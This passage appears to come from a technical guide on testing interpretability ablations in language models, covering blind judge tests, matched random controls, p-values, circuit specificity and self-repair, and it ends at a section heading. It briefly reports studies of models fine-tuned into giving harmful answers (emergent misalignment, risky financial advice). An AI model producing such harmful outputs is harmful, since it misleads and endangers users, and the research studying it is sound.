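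Unlike all the measures so far, a blind test doesn't require the researcher to know what to look for. The researcher runs the original and the ablated model on the same prompts and sets some of the pairs of outputs aside. One judge reads the remaining pairs and describes how the two models' outputs differ, without being told which component is missing or what the researcher thinks it means. The description might be "The second set describes films without evaluating them". A second judge then receives this description and the held-out pairs, with the two outputs in each pair in random order, and picks the output that better fits the description of the ablated model. If the description is useless, the second judge should be right 50% of the time.

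Suppose the judge sorts 72 of 100 pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 72 is 4.4 standard deviations above chance. The probability of getting at least 72 by guessing is about 6 in a million. The judge's long-run success rate probably lies between 63% and 80%. If it recognised the difference in some pairs and guessed on the rest, it recognised about 44 pairs and guessed correctly on 28 of the other 56.

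This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. A hundred pairs from ten prompts contain much less information than a hundred from different prompts. It also assumes that the researcher tested only one description. The chance of getting 59 or more right by luck is about 4.4%, so with 20 useless descriptions there is a 60% chance that at least one reaches 59. A score of 72 would easily remain significant after correcting for 20 descriptions.

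Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, trained GPT-3 to propose descriptions of how two sets of texts differ, then used another model to check which description held up on a larger sample. On 54 tasks, their best system produced something close to the human description 76% of the time. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, applied the idea to pairs of language models. Their judges compared each pair of outputs in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. The system could tell which model had written a response 80% of the time using about ten descriptions together.

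Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, come closest to the blind test described here. One model writes a description for each group of related prompts. Another scores how well held-out outputs fit the description, without being told which of the two models being compared produced them. They then apply a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions at 5%. They report the result as AUC, the chance that a random output from one of the compared models scores higher than a random output from the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

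To check the method, they instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. For every persona, each of the four runs produced at least one description that matched it. Averaged over the groups of prompts, 65% of descriptions matched. But the descriptions that missed the persona also sorted outputs well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that matched. They usually described a related but vaguer trait. A high score in the blind test is therefore good evidence that the outputs differ recognisably, but weaker evidence that the description names the right difference.

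A judge can also recognise damage to the text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared a Gemma model with a version trained to assume that its user is female. Both of the paper's methods detected that the altered model gave shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive answers, but neither detected the assumption about gender, which rarely showed in the answers to those prompts. Similarly, a judge could use the description "The second text is less coherent" to sort 72 of 100 pairs after an ablation, even though that description has nothing to do with sentiment.

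A researcher can guard against this by writing a description of the predicted change before removing the component, then giving the judge both that description and a rival one that mentions only poor quality. If the judge sorts the pairs equally well using the rival description, the result does not support the proposed meaning. Testing whether removing other components would produce equally recognisable changes requires a separate comparison.

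Forced choices can also miss a change that is consistent but rare. Kempf and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One resulting description, that the fine-tuned version gave harmful advice, applied to only 3.4% of held-out pairs but always identified the right model in those pairs. A judge that had to choose every time would guess on the other 96.6% and score about 52%, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from chance with 100 pairs. Kempf and colleagues let their judge answer "neither", and they report how often a description applies and how often it is right when it does.

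The choice of prompts can affect whether a test finds a coherent change. Pope and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Among 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, no description passed the test. Among 50 groups that asked the model to complete text about people and other subjects, about 10 passed, though with an average AUC of only 0.59. The altered model more often left blanks or got facts wrong.

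Blind descriptions are most useful for finding side effects that nobody thought to measure. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model, including one involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard set of yes-or-no questions found almost no change, but the blind descriptions showed that the model had begun to drift towards the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union.

A similar test applies to a component's name. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) steered models with one feature at a time and gave a judge a feature's description and three sets of the resulting texts. One set came from the described feature and the other two from random features, all steered at strengths that produced the same KL divergence, so the judge couldn't rely on the size of the change. For SAE features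 of Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time when the description was based on texts that activate the feature, and 57% of the time when it was based on words the feature makes more likely. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The effect of removing a component may therefore not match its name, even if the name correctly describes the inputs that activate it.

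### When accuracy rises and the language changes

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the obvious measure was misleading. It examines an edit that other researchers had proposed for improving mathematical reasoning in many languages. Those researchers thought that differences between languages act as noise in the middle of a model, so weakening those differences there should help it reason.

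They first computed the average state for each of eleven languages from 7,500 translated mathematics problems. The main directions along which these averages differ form the language subspace. In Qwen2.5-7B, they projected each state onto this subspace, subtracted part of the projection in layers 10 to 19 and added part of it back in layers 20 to 27. The standard setting used 30% of the projection, so this was partial removal followed by amplification. The edit applied only while the model read the prompt.

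The model then attempted 250 school problems in each language. Punglia and colleagues scored every response on whether the answer was correct, whether it stayed in the language of the problem, and whether it did both.

| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half the standard dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, standard dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

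Editing ten directions gave the highest accuracy of the 37 versions tested. About 81 more of the 2,750 responses were correct, but about 242 fewer were both correct and in the right language, because the model started answering many problems in another language. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that removing language information improves reasoning.

The length limit may have contributed to the gain. Without any edit, 79% of the Telugu responses and 37% of the Bengali ones reached the limit of 512 tokens. Telugu usually takes many more tokens than English, so a model that switches to English is more likely to finish within the limit.

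Editing a single direction raised the joint score by 1.6 points, or about 44 responses. Punglia and colleagues chose this version for its joint score and measured it on the same problems, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems. Only three of the 37 versions improved the joint score.

To test whether the edit could remove language information, they also projected the subspace out completely, at a single layer each time. In three of the four models, the accuracy of a probe trained on the original states dropped from 100% to between 24% and 36%. But a new probe trained on the edited states identified the language with over 99.7% accuracy in every setting, so the information was still present in directions outside the subspace. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance, which they found without using language labels, lowered the old probe's accuracy about as much. The old probe's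 failure therefore shows only that the states had moved away from those the probe was trained on.

For another control, Punglia and colleagues left the activations alone and changed the prompt. Each problem normally follows eight worked examples in its own language. The researchers replaced these examples and the answer cue with English or Chinese versions, but left the problem unchanged. Averaged over nine languages, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.8 points with English examples and 3.4 points with Chinese ones, close to the 2.95-point gain from the edit. The share of responses in the right language fell by 65 and 95 points, respectively. In the other models, English examples also raised accuracy every time, but Chinese ones did so only sometimes. The joint score fell in all of them.

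The similar gain suggests a simpler explanation, that the model does better when something moves it towards a language in which it is stronger. But it does not prove that the edit and the new examples work in the same way, and the two experiments used different length limits.

The separate scores could not show whether the edit was worthwhile. With 65.75% of responses correct and 80.58% in the right language, the share meeting both conditions could be anywhere from 46.33% to 65.75%, depending on how the failures overlap. The original score of 62.62% falls within that range. Only scoring both conditions on the same responses showed that the edit had made the results worse. When removing sentiment, the researcher should likewise record for each review whether the reply is well formed, whether it no longer takes a side, and whether it still gets the film's plot and actors right, then count the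 replies that meet all three.

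## Comparing the effect with removals of other components

Removing a large part of a model's state usually does some harm, whatever the part means, because the later layers then receive a state unlike those that real text produces. So if a model stops favouring the right verdict after losing its sentiment direction, the researcher needs to know whether removing a different component of the same size would have had the same effect.

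### Random directions as a first control

Elazar and colleagues already included a comparison of this kind in their 2021 work on amnesic probing. They trained a classifier to predict a property from BERT's states, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated both steps until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common class. For coarse parts of speech, this removed 264 directions, so the control removed 264 random ones. If the random removal did as much damage as the targeted one, they concluded that they had no evidence that BERT used the property.

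This control becomes uninformative when the removal takes out nearly all of a state's directions. A state in this version of BERT has 768 entries, and the method removed 738 directions for grammatical relations such as subject and object. Accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, because a model with so little left will fail whatever the lost directions represented.

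In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three properties. They also tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, the average state of that class minus the average of all the others. For grammatical relations, it removes 41 directions, while the original method removed 779. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal. Before removal, it was 94.1%.

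| Property | Original method, targeted | Original method, random | Mean projection, targeted | Mean projection, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random removals did more damage than targeted ones for two of the three properties. Targeted removals did more damage for all three with mean projection and with LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear classifier could use.

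In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the removed information by attaching the correct label to each edited state and retraining the final step of the model. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. Accuracy rose to 97% for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably destroyed other information too. After mean projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got accuracy back to about 97% for all three properties. These figures slightly overstate the recovery, because retraining with labels improves even an undamaged model by a few points.

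Mean projection passes the random control partly because the control is weak. Removing 41 random directions lowered BERT's score by at most 0.3 points, so any targeted removal that did noticeable damage would have passed.

### How little a random direction contains

Suppose a state has 4,096 entries and a length of 100. Its squared length, 10,000, is the sum of its squared amounts along any 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. The squared amount along a random direction therefore averages 10,000 / 4,096 = 2.44, so the typical amount is √2.44, or about 1.6. The amount of a dominant component might be 60.

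Removing the dominant component reduces the state's squared length by 36% and its length from 100 to 80. Removing the random direction reduces the squared length by 0.024% and leaves the length at 99.99. A researcher would have to remove about 1,475 random directions to match the first reduction. The two removals differ in both size and the meaning of what is removed, so comparing their results can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of size.

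Some published controls have this weakness. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compares a learned direction with 500 random ones. The learned direction held between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variance, depending on the model. The random directions averaged between 0.05% and 0.26%, and none held as much as the learned direction.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that projecting out a concept's direction reduced the separation between classes of states by 66% on average, and that the typical effect was about 2,550 times that of a random direction. That ratio mostly reflects how many dimensions the model has, because a random direction in *d* dimensions removes about 1/*d* of the separation. With 4,096 dimensions, for example, a direction that removes 66% would have a ratio of about 2,700.

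Removing the same number of directions in each case doesn't solve the problem either. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on narrow data that normally makes its answers harmful on unrelated topics too. Removing a small set of persona directions throughout training cut such answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model has 5,120 dimensions, so eight random directions, say, would contain only about 0.16% of a state's squared length, and the persona directions may well have contained much more. Removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which suggests that the removal interfered with more than the spread to other topics.

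The size of the removal is also an open question in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. In that paper, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct "derailed" when it replied with a clarifying question instead of doing the task. As described in the first section, ablating the fitted direction more than halved the number of derailed responses in each set of 50, while ablating a random direction hardly changed it. With the fitted direction ablated, 14 responses in the first half of the items stopped derailing and 2 started, while in the second half 18 stopped and none started. The directions fitted on the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so the result does not depend on one particular sample.

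The main text doesn't report how much of the state each ablation removed. The fitted direction came from layer 40, where states have 8,192 entries and a median length of 12.1, so removing a random direction there would typically change a state by about 12.1 / √8,192 = 0.13 units. In the paper's steering experiment, a push of 3 units against the fitted direction lowered the derail rate from 40% to 16%. A change of 0.13 units might be too small to affect the rate. However, both ablations acted at all 80 layers, where small changes can add up. The random ablation changed the wording of most responses, which shows that it had some effect, but not that the effect was comparable in size to that of removing the fitted direction.

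Steering in both directions gives better evidence, because general damage would be unlikely to both eliminate derailing and increase it. Pushing 12 units one way eliminated derailing, and pushing the same distance the other way raised it to 86%.

### Controls that are harder to beat

A better control keeps the size of the change and randomises its direction. Where the real removal subtracts the state's amount of u along u, the control subtracts the same amount along a random direction r:

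h′ = h − (h · u) r.

In the example, the real removal and the control both subtract 60 units, but the resulting states differ in length. The real removal shortens the state to 80, while the control lengthens it to about √(100² + 60²) ≈ 117 because r is almost perpendicular to the state. Rescaling both results to a length of 100 eliminates this difference.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compared changes of equal length in a patching experiment. In 72 cases where a model failed, the researchers moved its state halfway towards the state from a clean version of the same case. This corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 2.8% for random changes and 1.6% for random changes at right angles to the useful one. The size of the change therefore can't explain the result. However, each case had its own correction, so the experiment doesn't show that any one direction has a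 general meaning.

Controls for SAE features need to be matched differently, because many features are inactive on a given text and removing an inactive feature does nothing. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until their combined contribution to the state is about as long as the target features' contribution. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matches features by how often and how strongly they are active. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction made Llama-3.3-70B correct itself less after steering, while ablating any of three matched sets of 26 random features did not. The two kinds of ablation affected the quality of the model's first attempts similarly, so the targeted ablation apparently did not reduce self-correction just by being more disruptive.

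A random change of matching length may still be too weak a control, because natural states differ mainly along a few directions and later layers may be much more sensitive to those. The researcher should therefore compare removing the dominant component with removing other high-variance components, such as PC2 to PC10 or random mixtures of them. If none is large enough alone, the researcher can remove several together. In the language study by Punglia and colleagues, for example, high-variance directions chosen without language labels disrupted a language probe about as much as the language directions did. The researcher should also check the control components for massive activations, because removing these can ruin the output for unrelated reasons.

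In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the choice of control matters. They steered Qwen3-14B away from agreeing with users' mistaken claims and scored the effect with a logit difference. They matched the controls by side effects instead of length, setting the strength of each direction to produce a KL divergence of about 0.1 on unrelated prompts. The tested direction had an effect of 4.23.

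| Control directions | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number with a larger effect than the tested direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Fitted after reversing random pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Removing the tested direction had a much larger effect than removing random directions, but the strongest directions of the other two kinds came close, and four had a larger effect. The last row shows controls made with shuffled labels. The researchers had computed the tested direction by averaging the differences between the model's states on pairs of contrasting texts. For each control, they reversed a random selection of the pairs and averaged again, which keeps the data and the method but removes the consistent link to the label.

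Meaningless labels can yield effective directions because shuffling them doesn't fully remove the difference that the pairs share. Suppose the two texts in every pair differ by the same vector d. Reversing about half of the pairs and averaging gives a short vector along d, and rescaling it to the standard length gives either d or −d. Real differences vary from pair to pair, so the recovery is only partial. In this experiment, a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the tested one, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Using more pairs doesn't help much, because the average gets shorter but the rescaling cancels that out.

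Some of the shuffled-label controls are nearly the same direction as the one being tested, so a direction can fail to beat them and still have its proposed meaning. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside the result. They still counted their own comparison as failed because they had fixed the criterion in advance.

They also found that directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the tested one had 73% of its effect, so many quite different directions can evidently shift the same pair of logits. A further control would compare the component with others equally aligned with the outcome. The gradient g of the logit difference is the direction in which a small change to the state raises that difference fastest, and the effect of any small change is roughly its dot product with g. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of 1/64, or 0.016, with g. If the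 sentiment direction has a cosine of 0.2, it will shift the logits about 13 times as far as a typical random change of the same length, even if it has nothing to do with sentiment beyond the words "great" and "terrible".

To build a control with the same alignment, let ĝ be g scaled to length 1 and w a random direction at right angles to it. Then

r = 0.2 ĝ + 0.98 w

has length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with g. Small changes along r move "great" and "terrible" apart as much as the sentiment direction does, so this comparison can't use those two words as its measure. The difference has to appear elsewhere, for instance in other verdict words or in the number of stars the model predicts. A direction that merely promotes the word "great" should do no better there than the controls. Luo and colleagues measured alignment with the tested direction, not with the outcome, so their experiment doesn't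 answer this question.

When the components removed are heads, feed-forward blocks or neurons, a control should contain the same number of each type as the set being tested. Li and Subramani report that feed-forward blocks make up about 4% of the heads and blocks in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. Nearly all the components in a random sample drawn without regard to type would be heads, and a head usually has far less effect than a block.

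### How many controls, and on which prompts

Suppose the researcher ablates a sentiment direction and 199 matched controls, and the sentiment direction has the largest effect. If it were no different from the controls, each of the 200 would be equally likely to come first, so the probability of this result would be 1 in 200. More generally, if *b* of *B* controls do at least as well as the tested component,

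p = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1).

Here *b* is 0 and *B* is 199, which gives p = 1/200 = 0.005. If three controls had matched or exceeded the sentiment direction's effect, p would be 4/200 = 0.02. The numerator includes 1 for the tested component itself, so p is never zero.

The number of controls limits how small p can get. With a single random direction, p cannot fall below 1/2. *Geometric Evolution Maps* uses ten for each concept and model, so the minimum is 1/11, or 0.09, however large the ratio of the effects. Its 472 cases are much stronger evidence together. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 controls of each kind. Because they were testing against three kinds, they had to multiply p by three, which made the minimum 3/101, or about 0.03, too high to meet their threshold of 0.01. They needed at least 299 controls of each kind and used 320.

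A small p-value means only that the effect is unusual among these controls on these prompts. An effect larger than those of 199 random directions may be less impressive than one that ranks fourth among 200 high-variance directions. The p-value also does not show whether the effect would recur on other reviews, and judging that depends on the number and variety of prompts.

The calculation also fails if the researcher chose the component for its effect on the same prompts. Suppose 1,000 components have no influence on sentiment, and their measured effects differ only by chance. The researcher picks the one with the largest effect and compares it with 199 others that also have no influence. The chosen component will have the largest effect of all 1,199 with probability 1,000/1,199, so it will reach p = 1/200 in 83% of such searches.

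Measuring both the chosen component and the controls on fresh prompts removes this advantage. Drawing new controls from all eligible components, without looking at their scores, gives a fairer comparison than using rejected components that scored low on the old prompts, because the researcher already knows that those do little.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the layer and strength for steering seven behaviours in four models, then froze these choices before the final test on fresh data. The intended effects carried over well, with a correlation of 0.945 between old and new data. Side effects were less predictable. Raj had selected settings expected to lower accuracy by no more than one percentage point on any of three standard benchmarks, but only 37.5% of the settings kept their effect and stayed within that limit on fresh data. Claims that a removal leaves other abilities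 intact should therefore be tested on new prompts, as should claims about its main effect.

### Removing another task's circuit

Li and Subramani compared removing a task's circuit with removing random parts and with removing circuits for other tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, choosing between two names, and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every head and feed-forward block influenced the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts they kept for at least half of the prompts. They then set these parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

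The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. If addition loses 40 points without the addition circuit and an average of 25 points without each of the others, the gap is 15 points. Barez and colleagues' specificity score, described in the first section, instead compares the effects of a single removal on several behaviours.

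Li and Subramani used two methods to estimate each part's influence. EAP-IG multiplies the difference in a part's activity between two matched prompts by a gradient of the answer's score. RelP replaces the gradient with a rule that distributes credit backwards through the layers. The last column below gives the median share of a single prompt's most influential parts that are also in the task's circuit.

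| Circuit made of | Method | Specificity gap | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of heads and blocks did clearly more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of each type. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage, so the model seems to need these parts for nearly everything. A researcher who had compared the circuits only with random sets would have concluded that each circuit performs its own task.

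With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined parts. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%, so which parts a circuit contained depended more on the method than on the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink.

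Li and Subramani also built stricter circuits from parts that ranked high on every prompt, and ablated only the parts that a second task's circuit lacked. For every task except addition, this reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the circuit's own task. For addition, it removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Circuits of individual neurons passed the specificity test, but a task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given prompt. On the task of choosing between two names, ablating the neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy. Results for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B were similar to those for neurons.

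The gap can also be small because every removal greatly reduces accuracy. If removing any one of the circuits reduces accuracy to zero, the gap is zero even if the task's own circuit is much more important than the others. Smaller removals, or a measure such as the logit difference, can show whether this has happened.

### When the control does as much damage

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) compared block ablations in image classifiers with controls of equal size. Replacing a block's output with its average adds a vector, the average minus the actual output, to the running total. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If the ablation adds (3, −1, 2), the control might add (2, 3, −1), which has the same length and enters at the same place but is unrelated to what the block computed. They used ten shuffles per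 block and 50,000 images.

In the smallest version of MambaVision, removing one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled changes, used as controls, did almost the same damage, with an average difference of less than 0.02 points. Removing the block did significantly more harm than its controls for only one block. The differences between blocks mostly reflect how fragile the model is at each position, but without the controls they would have seemed to reflect what the blocks compute.

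The same test found clear differences in two other image models, so it can detect them. Real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than the controls in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. In some blocks, the controls did more damage. Shuffling the change in DeiT-Small's first layer did 10.1 points of damage, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation, possibly because shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore added a control that keeps every number in place and flips some of the signs. It led to the same conclusion for MambaVision.

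MambaVision's blocks could still compute something useful despite this result. Removing a single block did so little damage that the difference could only be small, but relative to the damage, it was about as large as in Swin-T. When Kousar and Zia removed all the attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that preserved the alignment between blocks.

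A single control can also be misleading. For the first block of Swin-T, the real ablation did 1.65 points more damage than one shuffled control, but only 0.32 points more than the average of ten.

A removal can also have a larger effect than its controls and still fail to support the proposed meaning. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) looked for SAE features that detect ungrammatical sentences. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with one sentence grammatical and the other not, and chose the features that were more active on the ungrammatical ones. If these features detect errors and lower the probability of the sentence, ablating them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable.

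Hardy and Padó set three conditions for the ablation. It had to raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than ablating an equal number of random features did, leave the probability of grammatical sentences nearly unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. They tested 13 kinds of grammatical rule in six models.

Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 kinds of rule met the first condition with statistical significance. Only one, in GPT-2, significantly met all three. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 is typical of the rules that did not. Ablating 15 chosen features made ungrammatical sentences about 1.30 times as probable, while ablating random features made them slightly less probable. But ablating the chosen features also made grammatical sentences 1.26 times as probable, so these features seem to affect the probability of sentences in general.

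The random features matched the chosen ones in number but not in activity. Hardy and Padó chose their features for their activity on ungrammatical sentences, so removing the random ones probably took less from the state. A stricter control would make the first condition harder to meet, but it would not change the effect on grammatical sentences, which was the main reason the hypothesis failed.

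## When later layers compensate for the removal

If removing a component hardly changes the output, the model may not need the component, later layers may have made up for the loss, or the model may hold the same information somewhere else. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to separate what the component writes to the output from how the output changes when the component is removed.

### Direct and total effects

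Because the residual stream is a running total, the logit of the right answer is also a sum. Each part of the model contributes the dot product of its update at the last token with the output direction for that answer. (This is exact only while the divisor in the final normalisation stays the same.) This contribution is the part's direct effect. The part's total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates it and recomputes all later layers.

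Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.6. The rest of the model has made up 1.4. Here is one way that could happen:

| Contribution to the logit | Intact model | Head ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later attention heads | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Later feed-forward blocks | −1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
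| Change in the final normalisation | | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |

Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, so here it is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Ranking heads by total effect would put this head below one that adds only 0.7 to the logit but whose removal later layers don't compensate for.

The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect, because a head may write nothing towards the answer itself but supply information that later layers need. Papers also define these terms differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), for example, defines the total effect as the effect of changing the model's input, and the indirect effect as the part that passes through a given component.

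### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer or feed-forward block at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the token the intact model ranked first.

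For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes what the layer writes and may also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less after the ablation.

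Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, it was close to a fixed fraction of the ablated layer's direct effect, and a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Attention did most of the compensating after early ablations, while feed-forward blocks did nearly all of it after an ablation at layer 23. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer after the 13th.

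Other researchers had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows the effect, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

McGrath and colleagues use a tiny model to show that two different mechanisms can hide an ablation. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals some input u. With a backup, f is 0 while x is present and becomes u when x is missing, so y is always u. With erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0 and x never affects it. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, even though the model had been using x in the backup case.

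### Repair of single heads

Whole layers are large and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports ablating single attention heads on ordinary pretraining text. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with values from unrelated text and focused on the 2% of tokens where that head had its largest direct effect.

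For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated for the ablation, but the amount varied too much to summarize with a single percentage. With the same head ablated, the model might compensate for almost nothing on one token and overcompensate on another, leaving the correct token's logit higher than before the ablation. Some heads had large direct effects that were nearly useless for predicting what ablating the head would do.

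Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair, although no attention layer or feed-forward block comes after them. The cause is the final normalisation, which enlarges what remains because removing a head usually shortens the state. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then in this simple case

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

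If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 15, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change of scale has made up more than half of the 0.5 loss. Competing logits also grow by 2%, so a logit difference of 3 would gain only 0.06. This is another reason to measure differences between answers instead of single logits.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values and treat the figure as rough. It also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

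Much of the feed-forward response came from a few neurons that normally offset part of the head's contribution and did so less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last block often compensated for a tenth or more of an ablated head's direct effect. The neurons that did this varied from text to text, so a researcher can't identify them once and switch them off for every prompt.

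### Compensation that is already there

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had one explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does, and that nothing needs to activate when a component fails. They studied instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

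Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers changed their activity in steps. At a dose of λ = 1, the neurons kept their normal value for the statement. At λ = −1, they had the value for a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and λ = 0 was halfway between. The contribution of another direction to the verdict then followed a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ.

Suppose b is 0.1 and γ is −0.4. This direction then contributes −0.3 in the intact model, against the correct verdict, and +0.1 at λ = 0. The same rule gives both values, but a researcher who saw only these two points might conclude that the model had activated a compensating mechanism that adds 0.4.

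Of 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that stayed inactive until the signal fell below some level would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

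Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than the earlier 30%. This may be because they measured a difference between answers and swapped the core's value for its opposite, which does not necessarily shorten the state as a deletion does. Their evidence comes from one task and one token position, and they selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of negative slopes may be different for other tasks, positions or directions.

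Parts of a model also oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's update tended to point partly against the previous one, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Two unrelated vectors would have a cosine close to zero.

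When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's update in the input to the next layer, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the update, the next layer's own update sometimes pointed in the same direction as the missing one, mostly in the earlier layers. The next layer may therefore restore part of a removed component. But the researchers caution that complete removal creates an unusual state and that this response may have a separate cause. The pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

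### Freezing the later parts and removing the backups

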